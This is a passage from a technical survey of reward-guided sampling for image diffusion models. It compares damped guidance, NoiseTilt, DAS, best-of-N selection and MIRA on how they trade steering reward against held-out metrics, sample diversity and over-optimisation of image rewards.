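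Comparisons should also keep the number of images the user receives the same. If a service shows four images per prompt, four independent best-of-four runs take 16 samples. Four DPS images take about 20 samples' worth of computation on DeepMind's larger variant, and four images guided by a small latent evaluator take hardly more than four. Returning all four particles from one FK run would appear to take less computation than any of these, but the images could be near-copies.

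Each method should get the same number of trial runs for tuning, on prompts that the final test doesn't use. Best-of-N has only N to set, while guidance has a strength and often a schedule, so choosing these on the test prompts favours guidance. The results should include the steering reward, at least one score that no method used, and people's comparisons of the samples.

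## Missed modes, reward hacking and lost diversity

A higher score doesn't guarantee a better image. Lu describes the trade-off in choosing λ. A strong tilt risks reward hacking and a collapse onto a few kinds of sample, while a weak one leaves the samples poorly aligned with the reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that the approximations behind most guidance methods keep guided samples from following the tilted distribution, even when the reward is simple and the model is known exactly. The samples go too far toward the reward within their own mode (a cluster of similar samples) and don't move to a better one.

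### Overshooting within a mode

The exact guidance for a noisy latent comes from the soft value, which averages exp(λr) over all possible completions of the sample. In practice, a sampler averages over k generated completions, which Dandapanthula and Boffi call plug-in guidance. With one completion, plug-in guidance follows the reward's gradient at that completion.

They solve this case exactly for a model whose samples follow a Gaussian distribution and a reward equal to minus the squared distance from a point a. Suppose the samples are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, a is 3, and λ is 1. The tilted distribution then has mean 2 and variance 0.33. Plug-in guidance produces mean 3.23 and variance 0.14, so the average sample is past the point of highest reward and the samples vary too little. DPS makes the same error because its gradient equals the average plug-in gradient for a Gaussian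 model and this reward.

The push is too strong because it uses a single completion and leaves out the spread of the others. Completions that land near a dominate the average of exp(λr), and moving them would raise their reward only a little. In this Gaussian case, the exact push is smaller by a factor of 1 + 2λv_t, where v_t is the variance of the finished sample given the noisy latent. Using more completions corrects this only slowly, because the distance between the results with k completions and with one grows no faster than √(log k). Doubling this bound from its value at k = 8 would take 4,096 completions per step.

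Dandapanthula and Boffi instead divide λ by the missing factor, which takes no extra computation:

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t), with v_t = σ²t² / (t² + (1 − t)²σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's samples. In the example, λ_t starts at 0.33, reaches 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.89 at t = 0.2, and ends at 1. A smaller constant λ doesn't have the same effect. Lowering it to 0.55 corrects the variance but leaves the mean at about 2.3. Nobody knows σ for an image model, so the user has to tune it. The formula is also exact only for Gaussians that have the same variance in every direction.

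### Choosing between modes

Damping doesn't help a sample that is in the wrong mode. Suppose half of a model's samples lie near +μ and half near −μ, and the reward is 0 for positive samples and −R for negative ones. The table gives the share of samples that end up positive.

| Method | Formula | λR = 2 | λR = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 1 / (1 + e^(−λR)) | 88% | 99% |
| Plug-in guidance, any finite k | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
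| Best-of-four | 1 − 2⁻⁴ | 94% | 94% |

The reward is flat on each side, so its gradient is zero at every completion. Guidance therefore has no effect, and the seed alone determines the mode. A sloping reward would pull the sample toward the best point nearby, but once the modes have separated, a completion rarely lands in the distant one, so that mode's reward hardly affects the guidance.

Best-of-n works because it compares finished samples. It doesn't use λ, so it matches the exact tilt only with the right n, which is about three for λR = 2 and seven for λR = 5. It also needs the good mode to be reasonably common. If only one seed in 100 leads there, it takes 69 seeds to have an even chance of finding it.

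In a second test, the model's samples covered a two-dimensional checkerboard evenly, and the reward peaked at one point. Under the exact tilt, the variances in the two directions summed to 0.46. Plug-in guidance gave a sum of 1.93 with one completion and 1.40 with eight, because many samples stayed in squares far from the peak.

DPS and plug-in guidance can repair a poor seed if the fault lies within its mode, but otherwise they need another seed. Some other methods can, in principle, avoid this limit. Kim's covariance formula implies that the exact value function has a slope even where the reward is flat. A value model can learn this slope, though least accurately early in sampling, and LiDAR estimates it from whole drafts. Re-noising can also change the mode if it goes back to a point before the modes separated.

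### Tests on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi guided FLUX.1-dev with several rewards, at 28 steps and 512×512 pixels, using a network called a Diamond map to complete samples quickly. When the reward was brightness in one corner minus brightness elsewhere, ordinary guidance removed the welder described in the prompt. When the reward was blueness, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur. With ImageReward, it failed to produce the requested scene split between a miner underground and a family dinner above. Damped guidance kept the welder, the orange fur and the split scene. They report that it limited reward hacking at least as well as plug-in guidance with eight completions, using an eighth of the computation per step.

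In a test of mode selection, the reward was a vision-language model's log odds of answering yes when asked whether the image clearly showed a neon sign with the word "ECLIPSE". Damping raised the reward slightly and best-of-n raised it substantially, as the theory predicts for a fault that depends on the seed.

The evidence on FLUX consists mainly of example images. The researchers didn't ask people to compare the methods, and they show too few prompts to establish how often damping helps. They also define reward hacking more broadly than usual, as any excess reward gained by departing from the model's distribution. For example, the corner-brightness reward measures corner brightness correctly, and the guided image is wrong because increasing that reward moved the image too far from the prompt.

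### When the other scores fall

For learned rewards, the usual check is a held-out metric, a score that the sampler didn't use. Kim recorded five held-out metrics in each test of VaLoP and the methods compared with it. When StitchVM guided three generators by the aesthetic score or the CLIP score, 29 of the 30 held-out results were worse than without guidance. The exception was GenEval on SD 3.5 Large, which rose from 0.721 without guidance to 0.724 with it. The table shows the results for SD 3.5 Medium, with the steering reward in bold.

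| Guidance | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | CLIP | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 5.35 | 28.8 | 22.65 | 0.987 | 0.694 |
| StitchVM, aesthetic | 0.279 | **5.97** | 27.0 | 22.29 | 0.801 | 0.644 |
| VaLoP, aesthetic | 0.288 | **6.17** | 27.2 | 22.56 | 0.905 | 0.672 |
| StitchVM, CLIP | 0.248 | 4.88 | **34.4** | 21.66 | 0.688 | 0.625 |
| VaLoP, CLIP | 0.266 | 5.00 | **36.0** | 22.08 | 0.942 | 0.725 |

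The aesthetic score doesn't take the prompt into account, so raising it may make pictures prettier but less faithful to the prompt. That explanation doesn't fit the CLIP results as well, because CLIP is supposed to measure agreement with the prompt. StitchVM raised the CLIP score by 5.6 points, but the share of GenEval images with the right objects fell by almost seven points.

VaLoP reached an even higher CLIP score and raised GenEval, so part of the damage under StitchVM seems to come from inaccurate gradients rather than the reward. But better gradients don't solve the problem, since VaLoP still lowered HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score on all three generators under the CLIP reward. HPSv2 is a safer target, probably because it was trained on people's choices between images for the same prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward, StitchVM raised ImageReward on SD 3.5 Medium from 0.987 to 1.302,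 although GenEval still fell to 0.647.

### Making the push look like noise

*NoiseTilt* (Hwang, Min and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking partly to where guidance adds the gradient. An SDE sampler computes the mean of the next latent and adds Gaussian noise ε. Ordinary guidance adds the gradient to the mean, so the latent no longer looks like the noisy latents in the denoiser's training data.

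In high dimensions, Gaussian noise vectors nearly all have about the same length. For a FLUX latent with 65,536 numbers, that length is almost always between 254 and 258. Adding a push a tenth as long, at right angles to the noise, raises the average length from 256 to 257.3, nearly two standard deviations. Gradients also contain smooth patches and other patterns that noise lacks, and their effects can build up over the sampling steps.

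NoiseTilt leaves the mean alone and replaces the noise with

ε̃ = √ρ w + √(1 − ρ) ε

where ρ sets the strength and w is a "whitened" version of the reward gradient. To whiten the gradient, the sampler divides it into blocks and sorts its numbers within and across them. It clips each number to the range expected of Gaussian noise 99.99% of the time, then puts it back in its place. The sampler applies the same operation to several transformed versions of the array, which removes patterns that one pass would miss.

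NoiseTilt builds on gradient preconditioning, which Hwang and Sung (2026) developed for one-step generators in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*. These generators turn a seed directly into an image, so a program can improve the seed by repeatedly following the reward's gradient. Before each change to the seed, Hwang and Sung take the gradient's Fourier transform and adjust it in blocks of 16 frequencies until each block has the size expected of noise. This adds 0.04% to the running time. Their method reached about the same aesthetic score as the best earlier method in 30% of the time, and they report that held-out preference scores didn't get worse. NoiseTilt replaces the exact sizes with ranges, because forcing every block to the same size distorts a vector that already looks like noise.

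Hwang and colleagues tested NoiseTilt on FLUX with 45 animal prompts, using the aesthetic score as the reward. VQAScore, one of the held-out metrics, uses a vision-language model to score how well the image matches the prompt.

| Method | NFE | Aesthetic (reward) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25 | 6.03 | 0.276 | 1.05 | 0.964 |
| Best-of-20 | 500 | 6.73 | 0.289 | 1.14 | 0.960 |
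| DPS, best of 20 | 500 | 6.76 | 0.286 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| SVDD | 500 | 7.14 | 0.281 | 1.03 | 0.951 |
| NoiseTilt, one sample | 25 | 7.45 | 0.293 | 1.26 | 0.973 |
| NoiseTilt, best of 20 | 500 | 7.97 | 0.293 | 1.17 | 0.961 |

A single NoiseTilt sample achieves a higher reward than every other method without lowering any held-out score. It saves less computation than its number of function evaluations (NFE) would indicate, because each step also needs a backward pass through the generator.

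Two other tests are less favourable to NoiseTilt. With PickScore as the reward and 100 complex prompts, a single NoiseTilt sample had a higher PickScore than best-of-20 (0.222 against 0.215) but a lower ImageReward (0.53 against 0.69). In a video test, NoiseTilt raised the reward from −0.40 to 3.47, but the held-out measures of motion, appearance and consistency barely changed.

### Combining rewards

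A second reward can penalise images that exploit the first. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, steered toward

w · aesthetic + (1 − w) · 20 · CLIP

for seven values of w from 0 to 1. Their particle method, DAS, gave a better trade-off between the two scores than models fine-tuned for each reward and then blended. For a prompt about classic cars on a street "with people and a dog", it consistently included the dog when w was below 0.9, while the rival methods left it out of some images.

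Both scores were part of the steering reward, so this test shows a better balance between them but can't rule out errors they share. Such errors are plausible because the aesthetic predictor is built on CLIP features. For the same reason, a held-out preference score based on CLIP is only a partial check on a sampler steered by CLIP. DeepMind's mixture of evaluators for dynamic CFG has an advantage because its discriminator learned from real photographs instead of preferences or captions.

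### Selection also favours the evaluator's mistakes

Best-of-N picks the image with the highest score, so it tends to pick images that the evaluator overrates. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any gain in score is then error. Best-of-four raises the average score by 1.46 and the average true quality by 0.73, while best-of-64 raises them by 3.31 and 1.65. As N grows, the selected image's quality keeps improving on average, but the evaluator also overrates it by more.

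Rare, large evaluator errors are worse. If the evaluator wrongly gives its highest scores to one image in 1,000, best-of-four returns such an image 0.4% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. But best-of-N, unlike guidance, never makes an image more than N times as likely as before, so with a small N its output stays close to what the model normally produces.

Selecting at every step weakens this protection. If SVDD keeps the best of 20 candidates at each of 25 steps, a path can become up to 20 times as likely at each step, and up to 20²⁵ times as likely overall. Every candidate still comes from the model's step distribution, but the finished image may be one that the model would almost never make without steering. In the NoiseTilt tests, SVDD had a much higher aesthetic score than best-of-20, but its ImageReward and VQAScore were below those of the unsteered model.

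Best-of-20 improved HPSv2 and ImageReward there and lowered VQAScore only slightly. When applied to NoiseTilt samples, it raised the aesthetic score from 7.45 to 7.97 but lowered ImageReward from 1.26 to 1.17 and VQAScore from 0.973 to 0.961. With 45 prompts, these drops may be partly due to chance, but one would expect them if the extra selection mostly rewarded the evaluator's errors.

### Particles that keep to the tilted distribution

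Some loss of variety is intended, since the tilted distribution gives less weight to low-reward samples, but the methods described so far often lose more than that. In the Gaussian example, guidance left less than half of the correct variance, so four guided images may come from different modes and still each be too close to the typical image of its mode. Particle methods can lose variety because they copy whole samples. Singhal and colleagues note that SVDD, which continues from a single latent at every step, reduces output diversity. FK steering keeps more lineages, though fewer with the max potential than with the difference potential.

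Kim, Kim and Park reply that particles can follow the tilted distribution without over-optimising the reward. DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling) starts from the twisted diffusion sampler, which guides each particle with gradients and uses weights to correct for the guidance. It then adds tempering, which multiplies the reward by a factor that rises from 0 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end, so the final target is unchanged. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes the purpose of tempering as reducing the bias from inaccurate value estimates at high noise.

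In the earlier example, four particles had rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and at λ = 10 the two weaker ones together had about 0.5% of the weight. If tempering reduces λ to 1 at that step, the four shares become 15%, 20%, 31% and 34%, and the effective sample size rises from 1.7 to 3.7. Like the damped schedule, tempering limits the reward's influence while the early estimates are poor, but DAS also corrects its samples through the weights.

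On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the aesthetic score as the reward, particle sampling without tempering over-optimised that score even with 32 particles, and ImageReward was low. With tempering, four or eight particles scored well on both measures. This held for several tempering schedules.

In another test, the methods could query the aesthetic score only 1,024 times and had to learn a substitute for it. The table compares DAS with SEIKO, which fine-tunes the generator. Both used the same kind of substitute. LPIPS is the average perceptual difference between images, so a higher value means the images are more varied.

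| Method | Aesthetic (reward) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |

DAS scored 0.11 points lower on the reward but far better on everything else. This is good evidence against fine-tuning with a learned substitute, but it doesn't compare DAS with simple selection. Hwang and colleagues made that comparison on FLUX. When the reward was an aesthetic score, DAS reached 6.94 and matched or beat the unsteered model on every held-out metric, so it didn't over-optimise. But best-of-20 selection scored higher on HPSv2 (0.289 against 0.286) and ImageReward (1.14 against 1.06). When PickScore was the reward, best-of-20 beat DAS on PickScore itself and on ImageReward (0.69 against 0.52). DAS may have needed different settings for FLUX, since the original tests used the Stable Diffusion family.

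### Results judged by people

The results for VaLoP, NoiseTilt, gradient preconditioning and DAS come from automatic scores. Human raters evaluated Progressive Seed Pruning and, in DeepMind's study, compared dynamic CFG with FK steering, but neither test was about reward hacking.

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, asked people directly. They studied noise optimisation, which generates an image, follows the reward's gradient back to the seed and the noise in each step, and repeats this 50 times. An existing method, DNO, penalises noise that stops looking Gaussian. Zhai and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. When the reward was darkness, DNO made an almost black picture without the white cat in the prompt. MIRA penalises changes in the images instead:

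penalty = β Σ σ_t² (‖s₀‖² − ‖s‖²)

where s₀ and s are the density gradients along the original and the current sampling run, and β sets the strength. This stands in for the KL divergence, which is intractable. It is a rough substitute, since two very different runs have no penalty if their gradients are equally long. Even so, on a measure of distance from the original model's images, MIRA scored 0.063 and DNO 0.281.

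One hundred people compared images that MIRA and DNO generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the aesthetic score as the reward. They preferred MIRA's images in 80.3% of comparisons, even though DNO's had a higher average aesthetic score. On SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, MIRA won only 55.8% of comparisons. The smaller gap is consistent with HPSv2 being harder to exploit than the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, but the generators and prompts also differed.

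To compare MIRA with selection and particle methods, Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and gave MIRA the same running time as each competing method. With the aesthetic score as the reward, MIRA won 53% of comparisons against best-of-50, 58% against FK steering with 16 particles and 38% against DAS with eight. Each figure comes from only 45 prompts, so none differs clearly from an even split.
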